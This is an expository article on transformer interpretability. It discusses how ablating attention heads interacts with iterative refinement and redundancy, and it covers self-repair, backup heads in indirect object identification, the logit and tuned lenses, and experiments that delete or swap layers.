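# Iterative refinement and redundancy in transformer residual streams, and what they imply for ablating attention heads

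## The residual stream, attention heads and ablation

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, scores every token that might come next. Its layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which are small feed-forward networks that work on each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network runs, and they want to know which components produce a given behaviour. Their most common experiment is ablation, in which they switch a component off and measure how much worse the model does.

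The effect of ablating an attention head is not a reliable sign of whether the head is essential or idle, because a transformer's components add their outputs together and several may add much the same thing. According to one account, iterative refinement, successive layers make small corrections to a single developing prediction. Rushing and Nanda (2024) offer preliminary evidence for this account, which they call iterative inference, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If the account is right, removing one correction may reveal little about what the network could do without.

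### From tokens to logits

GPT-2 small, a model of 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, is the usual test case. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each, so 144 heads. At every position it starts from an embedding, a vector that encodes the token and its place in the text, and each layer adds its outputs to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. Write $e$ for the embedding, $h_{l,j}$ for the output of head $j$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ for the output of that layer's MLP, counting constant bias terms with the outputs. The vector after the last layer is then

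$$r = e + \sum_{l}\sum_{j} h_{l,j} + \sum_{l} m_l .$$

Textbooks describe an attention layer as concatenating the outputs of its heads and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products, so each head can have its own term in the sum.

Two steps turn $r$ into predictions. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

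$$\mathrm{LN}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit, or raw score, is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. Finally, the softmax exponentiates the logits and rescales the results into probabilities that sum to one, so the difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities.

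The only nonlinear step between $r$ and the logits is the division by $\sigma$. With $\sigma$ fixed at its value in the intact run, the logit of a token $t$ is also a sum, $\sum_c w_t \cdot c + b_t$, with one term for each component output $c$. Here $w_t$ is the token's unembedding row with the normalisation folded in, and $b_t$ is a constant. The term $w_t \cdot c$ is the component's direct effect on the logit. It excludes the indirect effect, which the component has by changing the inputs of later components.

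The linear formula is only an approximation, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream and removing one component rescales all the others. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the formula with the exact calculation, which subtracts the component from the final stream and then normalises again. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error for the heads of GPT-2 small was 49% of the average size of the true effect, so direct effects calculated with the linear formula are rough estimates.

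### What one head reads and writes

A head does two separable things. It works out where to look, and it works out what to copy from there. For the first, it multiplies the stream at its own position by one matrix to get a query, and the stream at its own and each earlier position by another matrix to get keys. The dot products of query and keys, after a softmax, give attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. For the second, it turns the stream $x_j$ at each of those positions into a value vector and adds up the values in proportion to the weights. The output at position $i$ is

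$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j .$$

The matrix $W_V$ selects what the head reads from the stream, and $W_O$ sets the directions in which it writes. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head works with 64, so two heads can write to the same subspace or to different ones.

A layer adds to the stream without replacing it: $x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_j h_{l,j} + m_l$. The $x_l$ term on the right is the skip connection, which lets information bypass every component. What an early layer writes stays in the stream until a later component writes its negative. If an experimenter ablates one head in layer 9, everything earlier layers wrote still reaches layer 10 and beyond, and the other eleven heads of layer 9 compute what they did before. Later layers receive a sum with one term missing or altered.

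Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that when an experiment overwrites a single component, the bypass still carries signals from the original prompt, and later nonlinear steps combine them with the altered output. The measured effect can therefore include an interaction, the amount by which one component's effect depends on the state of the others.

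### Switching a head off

The damage from an ablation is $F(\text{intact model}) - F(\text{ablated model})$, where $F$ is a chosen performance measure. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add the condition that the ablated model should differ from the original only in the value of the chosen component. Most studies follow this condition without stating it. The weights and prompt stay the same, but later components run again on the altered stream, so their outputs may change.

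Ablating an attention head means replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation with the head's output on another prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares the first two by splitting the output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Zero is not an inherently neutral replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but calls zero an arbitrary value. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant.

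Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer on one prompt, and its average output over the reference prompts would add 0.1. Zero ablation removes 0.5 of direct effect, and mean ablation removes 0.4. Resample ablation removes about 0.5 if the head's output on an unrelated prompt has no effect on this answer. The logit may fall by less than the direct effect removed. In an illustration from Rushing and Nanda, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, because downstream changes make up the other 0.3 (self-repair). The drop in the logit therefore understates the head's direct effect by more than half.

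The measured damage can also be too large. Li and Janson divide it into deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, and spoofing, the harm that the replacement value itself does. A spoofed value may make later layers treat the prompt as a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the rest of the stream in a way that never occurred in training. To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. For the median head or MLP on a simple language task, that constant caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. The best constant does the least damage by construction, but it carries no more information about the prompt than a zero does, so the extra damage from the other methods cannot come from deletion.

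Most work on attention heads measures performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a specified wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that this measure suits the architecture because a component that adds a vector to the residual stream adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference. Probability is less suitable because adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. But the logit difference doesn't distinguish a fall in the wrong answer's logit from a rise in the correct answer's.

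### Indirect object identification

Most later studies of redundant heads return to a task from Wang and colleagues called indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a prompt like "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to produce "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the task because the answer is a single token and the model gets some prompts wrong, about a fifth of them by that study's measure.

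Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over prompts that had the same template but three unrelated names. This average preserves information about the sentence's grammar but removes the information that one name recurs. To find direct effects, they devised path patching, which swaps in a head's output from a three-name prompt along only one path, such as the direct path to the logits, and freezes the other heads. They worked backwards from the output and identified 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both heads and layers numbered from zero.

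| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter little in the intact model; as a group, take over the copying of "Mary" once the name movers are gone |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
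| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the repeated subject |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9; less clearly 5.8, 5.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one and signal the repetition |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0; less clearly 0.10 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position, where the induction heads pick it up |

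Only four of the eight backup name movers closely resemble name movers, and one of the eight, 11.2, favours "John". Wang and colleagues used a threshold they call arbitrary to decide which heads belonged to the group.

### Three questions about a head

The word "necessary" tends to blur three questions: whether the head is active, in the sense that its output moves the result toward the answer in the intact run; whether the behaviour would survive the head's loss with the weights frozen; and whether further training could produce a network that does without it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes zero ablation of a head as "a clear test of necessity". *Thinking Sparks!* makes a more cautious claim, treating large damage only as evidence of necessity under complete removal.

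Damage is most relevant to a head's activity, but it can be misleading even there. For example, the head with a direct effect of 0.5 has a damage of only 0.2.

In a narrow sense, an ablation tests whether a behaviour survives with frozen weights. If the model still answers "Mary" without head 9.9, the behaviour has survived the loss of that head with that replacement value, but this does not show that it would survive other losses. When Wang and colleagues removed the MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did the task well except when they removed the first-layer MLP. When they removed all the later MLPs together, it could no longer do the task at all. Large damage does not prove that a component is irreplaceable either. A fall in the logit difference from 3.56 to 2.5 still leaves "Mary" about twelve times as probable as "John", and some of the fall may be spoofing.

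The clearest case of retraining involves the normalisation steps rather than a head. Baroni and colleagues replaced the varying $\sigma$ in GPT-2's normalisation layers with a constant. Doing so in every layer at once broke the model beyond repair. When they instead replaced one layer at a time and fine-tuned in between, the retrained model performed almost as well without the varying $\sigma$. After 300 training steps, GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.08 on held-out text, against 3.01 for a copy that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation intact.

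The thesis to test is that the damage from removing one attention head shows at most whether that head is active. The damage reflects what the head was adding while the other heads ran, but not what they could have supplied in its place. The thesis would be much weaker if heads mostly supplied different things. The damages from removing heads one at a time would then add up to the damage from removing them together, and a large damage from removing one head would suggest that it supplied something the rest of the trained network could not.

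## Reading predictions layer by layer

Heads can stand in for one another only if they push the residual stream towards the same prediction. Researchers can look for signs of this without removing any heads, by tracking how the stream changes from layer to layer in an ordinary forward pass. The idea that these changes are successive refinements comes from work on image recognition that predates the transformer.

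### Refinement in image networks

In a conventional deep network, each layer replaces the output of the layer before it. A residual network (ResNet) instead adds each block's output to a running vector, as a transformer does, and a highway network mixes old and new values through learned gates. By 2016 researchers knew that removing almost any single layer from a trained residual network did little harm, which is puzzling if every layer builds a new kind of representation from the last one. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that a run of blocks works on the same set of features. The first block estimates the features roughly, and later blocks improve the estimates without changing what each feature represents.

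To make this precise, let $a_i^k$ be the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ the value towards which that feature converges. The blocks preserve the feature's identity if the estimate is right on average over inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0 .$$

If this holds for two consecutive blocks, the second must add zero on average. Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer ResNet, whose blocks fall into four stages, and measured the error after each block. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero and its spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the blocks underestimated the final values.

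The shrinking spread is weaker evidence of refinement than it looks, because it could occur even if later blocks didn't correct errors in earlier ones. If each block added an unrelated random amount, the state after the fifth block would still tend to be closer to the final state than the state after the fourth, because fewer additions would remain.

### The first-order argument

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement in terms of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Write $\mathcal{L}(h)$ for the loss if the network's final classifier read the state $h$ directly. Block $i$ changes the state from $h_i$ to $h_i + F_i(h_i)$. When the block's output $F_i$ is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

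$$\mathcal{L}(h_i + F_i(h_i)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + F_i(h_i) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(h_i) .$$

The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The block therefore lowers the loss, to first order, when its output has a negative dot product with the gradient. Applying the same step to each of the remaining blocks, up to the final state $h_N$, gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_N) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{N-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(h_j) .$$

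Training lowers the left-hand side, so it tends to make the terms of the sum negative. Some terms can still be positive, because only the total matters and because the neglected higher-order terms can dominate for blocks with large outputs.

For a language model the gradient has a simple form. Hold the normalisation fixed, as in the formula for direct effects, and let $p_t$ be the probability that a direct readout of the current state gives to token $t$. If the loss is the negative log probability of the token $y$ that actually comes next, then

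$$-\nabla \mathcal{L} = (1-p_y)\,w_y - \sum_{t \neq y} p_t\, w_t .$$

An ideal refining layer would thus add the correct token's direction and subtract every other token's direction in proportion to that token's current probability. The correction approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. No layer can calculate this correction exactly, because the network doesn't have the next token. Training can at most produce a layer whose output lowers the loss on average in contexts of a given kind.

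Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four residual architectures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and calculated the cosine between each block's output and the gradient at its input. A cosine of −1 would mean that the block moves straight down the gradient, and 0 that it moves at right angles to it. The cosines were negative for all blocks and more negative for later ones, but the last block of a 110-layer network reached only about −0.1. In two of the architectures, however, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, and dropping the first one was catastrophic. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks mostly build representations and later blocks mostly refine them.

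A block that favoured the right class by a fixed amount, whatever the earlier blocks had done, would also have a negative cosine, so a negative cosine does not show that a block reacts to errors in the current state. Another of their experiments tests this more directly. They ran the last block of the 110-layer network 20 more times on its own output, scaling that output down to stop the values exploding. At every extra step, the block's output still pointed against the gradient. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53% on borderline test images, which a change of less than 10% in probability would flip. However, there were only about 51 such images, and the loss on the whole test set went up. When they made the later blocks share one set of weights during training, which should be harmless if the blocks all do the same job, the network performed badly until they gave each block its own normalisation.

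### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The sign of a cosine tells a researcher whether a layer moves the state in a useful direction, but not which token the model favours at that depth. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, gives an answer to that. It takes the stream $x_l$ on entry to layer $l$, skips all the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

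$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x_l) = W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(x_l) .$$

The full model calculates $W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(x_l + \sum_{k \ge l} F_k)$, where $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the logit lens sets all the $F_k$ terms to zero. In other words, it zero-ablates every later layer at once.

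Suppose an experimenter runs the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The text so far ends "we train GPT-3, an aut", and the next token is "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". After each layer, the experimenter normalises the residual stream at the position of "aut", multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get 50,257 logits, and notes the token with the highest logit. One of the early top tokens is "oreceptor", which would complete "autoreceptor", a real word but a strange one for an abstract about language models. Later layers settle on "oregressive". A few words further on, after "175", the top token is first "million" and finally a comma, although the abstract has "billion". The readouts approach the model's final output whether or not that output is correct.

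The intermediate predictions don't always approach the final one gradually. Another prompt contains a sentence about one meaning of the word "plasma", followed by a parallel sentence that stops just before the word is due again. The same model correctly ranks "plasma" first, but only in the last few layers. Before that, the token ranks low. This looks more like a piece of information arriving late than a rough guess being refined.

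How well the logit lens works also depends heavily on the model. Belrose and colleagues found that in the language models BLOOM and OPT 125M, it often ranked the *input* token first in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. It was also biased, systematically giving some tokens more probability than the final layer does. This bias was 4 or 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, measured by the KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another. By comparison, the bias between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a small and a large model from the same family, was 0.0068 bits.

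One reason for the failures is that the lens replaces the later layers' output with zero, which is as arbitrary here as it is when ablating single heads. If the later layers add a vector whose average is far from zero, the unembedding matrix normally receives that average as part of its input, and the lens removes it. Greff's condition that each block's output should average zero would have prevented this problem, but transformers don't have to satisfy it. The other reason is drift, which means that different layers may represent the same feature in different directions, so a matrix that decodes the last layer can decode an earlier one incorrectly.

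Belrose and colleagues dealt with both problems in the tuned lens, which passes the state through a learned matrix $A_l$ and adds a learned vector $b_l$ before decoding:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(x_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l x_l + b_l) .$$

They froze the model, ran text through it, and for 250 training steps adjusted each layer's own matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$ to bring the readout at that layer as close as possible to the model's final distribution. For the prompt above, the procedure at "aut" is the same as before, except that each state goes through its layer's translation before the unembedding. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens did at the same layers, with much less bias. A translation trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. That fits refinement because it means nearby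 layers hold the developing prediction in much the same form.

Each tuned lens translation is trained to reproduce the model's final output, so a good readout at layer 10 shows only that a simple transformation can recover the answer from the state, not that layer 10 has already written the answer in a form that later layers use. Belrose and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by training on the model's output rather than the true next token, so training does not reward the translation for picking up knowledge that the model lacks. They also found that the directions that most influence the lens tend to have a disproportionate influence on the model.

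### Two claims under one name

The lenses support the weak claim that intermediate readouts approach the final answer. "Refinement" often means something stronger, that later layers respond to the current error, so a different error would change what they do. Only the stronger claim predicts that later layers will compensate for an ablation.

Suppose that three layers raise a logit from 0 towards a target of 4 in each of two networks. In the first network the layers always add 2, 1 and 0.5, while in the second each layer adds half of the remaining gap.

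| Network | Logit after layers 1, 2 and 3, intact | Logit after layers 2 and 3, with layer 1 removed | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed additions | 2, 3, 3.5 | 1, 1.5 | 2 |
| Half of the remaining gap | 2, 3, 3.5 | 2, 3 | 0.5 |

A lens would give identical readings for the two intact networks. When layer 1 is removed, the first network loses the layer's whole direct effect of 2, while the second recovers three quarters of it. The first may still give the right answer because the remaining layers also favor it, but no later layer has compensated for the loss. To tell the networks apart, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether later layers behave differently.

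### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) both observed and intervened on models. They defined a layer's contribution as everything its heads and MLP add to the stream at one token. They computed the cosine between the contributions of every pair of layers and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. If layers simply accumulate information, the cosine should be near zero for layers that write unrelated information and positive for layers that reinforce each other.

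They found roughly this for layers that are not neighbours. Adjacent layers, however, opposed each other in five of the seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), with cosines typically between −0.3 and −0.15 and some as low as −0.4. The effect was clearest in the first two thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show it.

If two adjacent layers write vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.2 between them, the second cancels a fifth of what the first wrote, and most of its output is at right angles to the first. That cosine is also far from chance, since cosines between random vectors in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional stream have a standard deviation of about 0.016. Real contributions are less varied than random vectors, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared adjacent layers on mismatched tokens. By that stricter standard, even a cosine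 of −0.1 is about three standard deviations from the mean.

The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, a model with public training checkpoints, there was no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through pretraining. It had appeared in the middle layers by 21%, and then strengthened and spread. Normalisation is one possible cause. Heads and MLPs read a rescaled copy of the stream that doesn't preserve its true size, so one layer might write too much and the next might reduce it. But the opposition persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place their normalisation steps differently. Also, if later layers were only correcting for size, they would shrink the whole contribution evenly, but the reduction is uneven.

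One experiment tested whether a layer depends directly on the one before it by scaling the earlier layer's contribution. In the input to layer $i+1$, layer $i$'s contribution $a$ at a given token was multiplied by $1+\alpha$, for values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 1. The cosine between $a$ and what layer $i+1$ then wrote fell almost linearly as $\alpha$ increased. Doubling $a$ made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and shrinking $a$ weakened the opposition. At $\alpha = -1$, which removes $a$ from the input, the cosine turned positive, most strongly in the earlier layers, so the next layer wrote in part what had been removed.

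This is direct evidence that layers respond to changes in the stream. For the next layer, setting $\alpha = -1$ is equivalent to zero-ablating the whole previous layer. But the evidence doesn't fully support the claim about errors. The experiment measured opposition to the previous layer's output, not to the gradient of the loss, so the content that the next layer removes need not be wrong. A positive cosine also shows only the direction of the compensation, not how much of the lost effect on the answer it restores. Patrawala and colleagues add that extreme values of $\alpha$ put the model in states that never arise in normal use, and that the compensation may come from a different mechanism.

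The same study also tested whether the correction is selective. For small changes to its input, a layer behaves approximately like a matrix, its Jacobian. The eigenvectors of the symmetrised Jacobian are directions in the stream, and each eigenvalue gives the layer's response along one of them. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer cancels whatever arrives in that direction, 0 means it leaves the input unchanged, and 0.5 means it adds half as much again. The study examined the directions that carried most of the previous layer's contribution. Their eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5 in pairs of layers that opposed each other, and at 0 in other pairs. An opposing layer therefore cancels part of what the previous layer wrote and amplifies another part.

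Their propose-and-reject hypothesis is that one layer writes several candidate features and the next, with more context from its attention heads, removes the unsuitable ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer might cancel the two that don't apply. Consistent with this, correction is more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context, than on ordinary English words. They did not test the hypothesis itself.

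The result indicates that some of what a layer writes to the stream lasts for only one layer, rather than staying there and adding to the answer. A readout at a single depth therefore mixes durable content with content that the next layer is about to cancel, and Patrawala and colleagues argue that no method that decomposes the stream at one layer can separate the two. Their argument covers the logit lens, the tuned lens, and newer tools such as sparse autoencoders, which split a state into a list of learned features. It is an inference from cosines, since they did not measure how often a lens shows something that the next layer removes. It is weakest for GPT-2, where adjacent layers don't oppose each other and the logit lens works reasonably well.

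Accumulation describes attention heads better than it describes MLPs. When attention and MLP outputs were measured separately, the outputs of different attention layers were positively correlated. Most of the opposition came from MLPs, against both earlier MLPs and attention outputs. Agreement between attention layers is what we would expect if heads in different layers had similar effects, but a positive average cosine over whole layers does not show which heads those are.

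### A head that responds to the current prediction

The general opposition between neighbouring layers is absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain backup heads, which were first found in GPT-2 small. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this absence may be due to dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values to zero. However, an average over whole layers can hide a single head that responds to the state of the residual stream, and GPT-2 small has at least one. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers of the IOI task, and found that it does much the same thing across ordinary text.

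The prompt "All's fair in love and" gives an example of copy suppression. Components in earlier layers tend to predict a token that has already appeared, in this case "love". Head 10.7 forms its query from the residual stream at "and", which now carries that prediction, so it attends back to the earlier "love". It then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

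Two findings about the head's weights support the account. When McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a stream that predicts that token, the head attended most strongly to the same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token put that token among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

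In the gradient formula, this corresponds to the terms $-p_t w_t$, which subtract a token's direction in proportion to its current probability. Head 10.7 does this only for tokens that occur in the context, and does so whether or not the prediction is right. In the IOI task, it suppresses the correct name. It therefore responds to the current prediction, and only on average to the current error. This is still enough for an ablation to change its behaviour, because head 10.7 has less to suppress if an earlier head stops predicting "love". Backup heads, by contrast, attend *less* to a name when the name movers are copying it, according to McDougall and colleagues, who also find that the signal controlling them is mostly not the name's unembedding direction. A lens that translates states into tokens could easily miss this signal.

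### Recovery from corrupted prompts

If later layers correct errors in general, they should also correct errors in the prompt. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers to continue uncorrupted number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. At test time they blanked or replaced 10% to 90% of the numbers. The 10-layer model still got half of the answers right when 40% of the numbers were corrupt.

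They then compared the residual stream at the final position with its value on the clean version of the same sequence. The cosine similarity between the two stayed around 0.95 through all the layers when the model recovered the right answer, but fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it failed. The successful runs therefore don't show the pattern that error correction most naturally predicts, in which the state starts off course and returns.

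A simpler explanation is that a few intact numbers are enough to determine the rule of an arithmetic sequence, so a head that reads mostly from uncorrupted positions can find the answer without correcting anything. Replacing corrupted activations with clean ones gave results consistent with this. In the first layer, the replacement mattered about 20 times as much at corrupted positions as at clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, it hardly mattered at corrupted positions, and the effect had moved to the clean positions, especially the last one.

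Garg and Beck also ablated four, six or all eight heads of a single layer and found that accuracy stayed close to its usual level, on average over the layers they tried. This suggests that no single layer's heads are essential for recovery, although the average could hide a layer that matters a lot. It doesn't show that other heads changed what they were doing, a claim that their results support only weakly. Garg and Beck treat recovery from damaged input as a separate problem from compensation for a missing component. The results were also less clear in the five pretrained language models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, and with milder damage such as misspellings, the successful and failed runs often stayed about equally close to the clean state.

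## Deleting, swapping and repeating whole layers

If later layers mostly refine a prediction that earlier layers have formed, a trained network should still work without almost any single layer, and perhaps with some layers reordered. Researchers have tested this by deleting, swapping or repeating layers while keeping the prompt the same. The method is crude, since deleting one layer of GPT-2 small removes twelve heads and an MLP at once, but researchers have applied it to far more models and tasks than they have studied head by head.

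### Eight paths through three blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tried to explain why image networks with skip connections tolerate deletion. Each block $f_i$ adds its output to its input, so $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$. For three blocks, substitution gives

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big).$$

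A signal can go through each block or around it, which makes $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ paths from input to output. The paths are easiest to see if the blocks are linear, because the expression then multiplies out:

$$y_3 = (1+f_3)(1+f_2)(1+f_1)\,y_0 = (1 + f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_2f_1 + f_3f_1 + f_3f_2 + f_3f_2f_1)\,y_0 .$$

The term $f_3f_1$, for example, is the path through blocks 1 and 3 that bypasses block 2. Deleting block 2 sets $f_2$ to zero, which removes the four terms that contain it and leaves $1 + f_1 + f_3 + f_3f_1$. A network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and deleting any one block removes half of them. A conventional network has only the path $f_3(f_2(f_1(y_0)))$, so deleting any block breaks it. Real blocks are nonlinear, so the eight paths are routes that a signal can take, not separate terms in the output.

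Veit and colleagues deleted each block in turn from a trained 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks and measured its error on CIFAR-10. The error rose modestly for a few blocks that reduce the image's resolution and did not change noticeably for the others. In VGG, a conventional network, deleting any one of 15 layers reduced performance to chance. When they deleted ten random blocks from the residual network, about a thousandth of the paths remained and the error was around 20%, compared with about 6% for the intact network. The error also rose gradually as they swapped more random pairs of blocks.

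Veit and colleagues compared this behaviour to that of an ensemble, a group of models that vote, where losing a few members does little harm. But the number of paths can't explain the result by itself, because every deletion removes half of them and some deletions do much more harm than others. Path length is more informative. A path through $x$ of the $n$ blocks survives one random deletion with probability $1 - x/n$, so in a 54-block network a path through 10 blocks survives 81% of the time and a path through 27 blocks only half the time. Nearly all the gradient during training came from paths 5 to 17 blocks long, which make up less than half a percent of the total. When they trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that it used mostly short paths, its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

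### Deleting and swapping layers of language models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, did this more systematically with four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They zero-ablated each layer in turn, so that the stream passed it unchanged, and separately swapped each pair of adjacent layers. When layers 4 and 5 are swapped, for example, layer 5 reads what layer 3 produced, layer 4 reads the result, and layer 6 continues from there. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, though this range evidently excludes the worst layers. Losing up to 28% of that accuracy to a single intervention is mild only compared with the collapse of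 a conventional network.

Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the operations are commutative, meaning that their order doesn't matter. A short calculation shows what the swap tests. Two layers $f_a$ and $f_b$ in their normal order produce $x + f_a(x) + f_b(x + f_a(x))$. If their outputs are small, exchanging them changes the result by approximately

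$$J_b f_a(x) - J_a f_b(x),$$

where $J_a$ and $J_b$ are the layers' Jacobians. The swap is harmless when both responses are weak. In a network whose layers made fixed additions whatever they read, swaps would do no harm at all. Tolerance of swaps therefore supports the weak claim about refinement, that layers contribute to the same prediction, but counts slightly against the claim that each layer corrects what the previous one did.

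The first layer was an exception in all eight models. Deleting it or swapping it with the second layer made the model spread its probability thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, which turns raw token vectors into the form that all later layers read. Their claim that its output depends only on the current token cannot be quite right for GPT-2 small, where the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10 attend to earlier tokens. The main idea still fits the IOI results, in which the first layer's MLP was the only MLP whose removal on its own did serious harm. The end of the network is sensitive too, though less consistently. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some models but left most of GPT-2's predictions intact.

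### Four stages of inference

The model cannot do without its first layer, which does not fit the idea that every layer improves the current prediction a little. Lad and colleagues propose instead that the layers fall into four overlapping stages.

In the first stage, *detokenization*, heads combine nearby tokens into words and names. For example, head 5 of layer 2 in Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier tokens of a long word to its last token. In the second, *feature engineering*, the model computes properties of the text before it produces a clear prediction of the next token. Lad and colleagues looked for this stage by training linear classifiers on the residual stream to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The classifiers were most accurate in the middle layers, where the logit lens predictions were still very uncertain.

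From about the midpoint, the readout's distribution over tokens narrows. In this stage, *prediction ensembling*, many MLP neurons raise the logits of particular tokens, and the density of these neurons peaks about 85% of the way through the network. In the last stage, *residual sharpening*, neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens become more common and the distribution narrows further.

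The prediction changes little until the second half of the network, so "refining a prediction" describes only the last two stages well. Earlier layers may refine features, but researchers can't measure that from next-token probabilities. Jastrzębski and colleagues found a similar division between early and late blocks in image networks. The boundaries between the four stages are approximate, and the stages describe averages over many tokens, so a particular token may not follow them.

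### Repeating and reordering the middle layers

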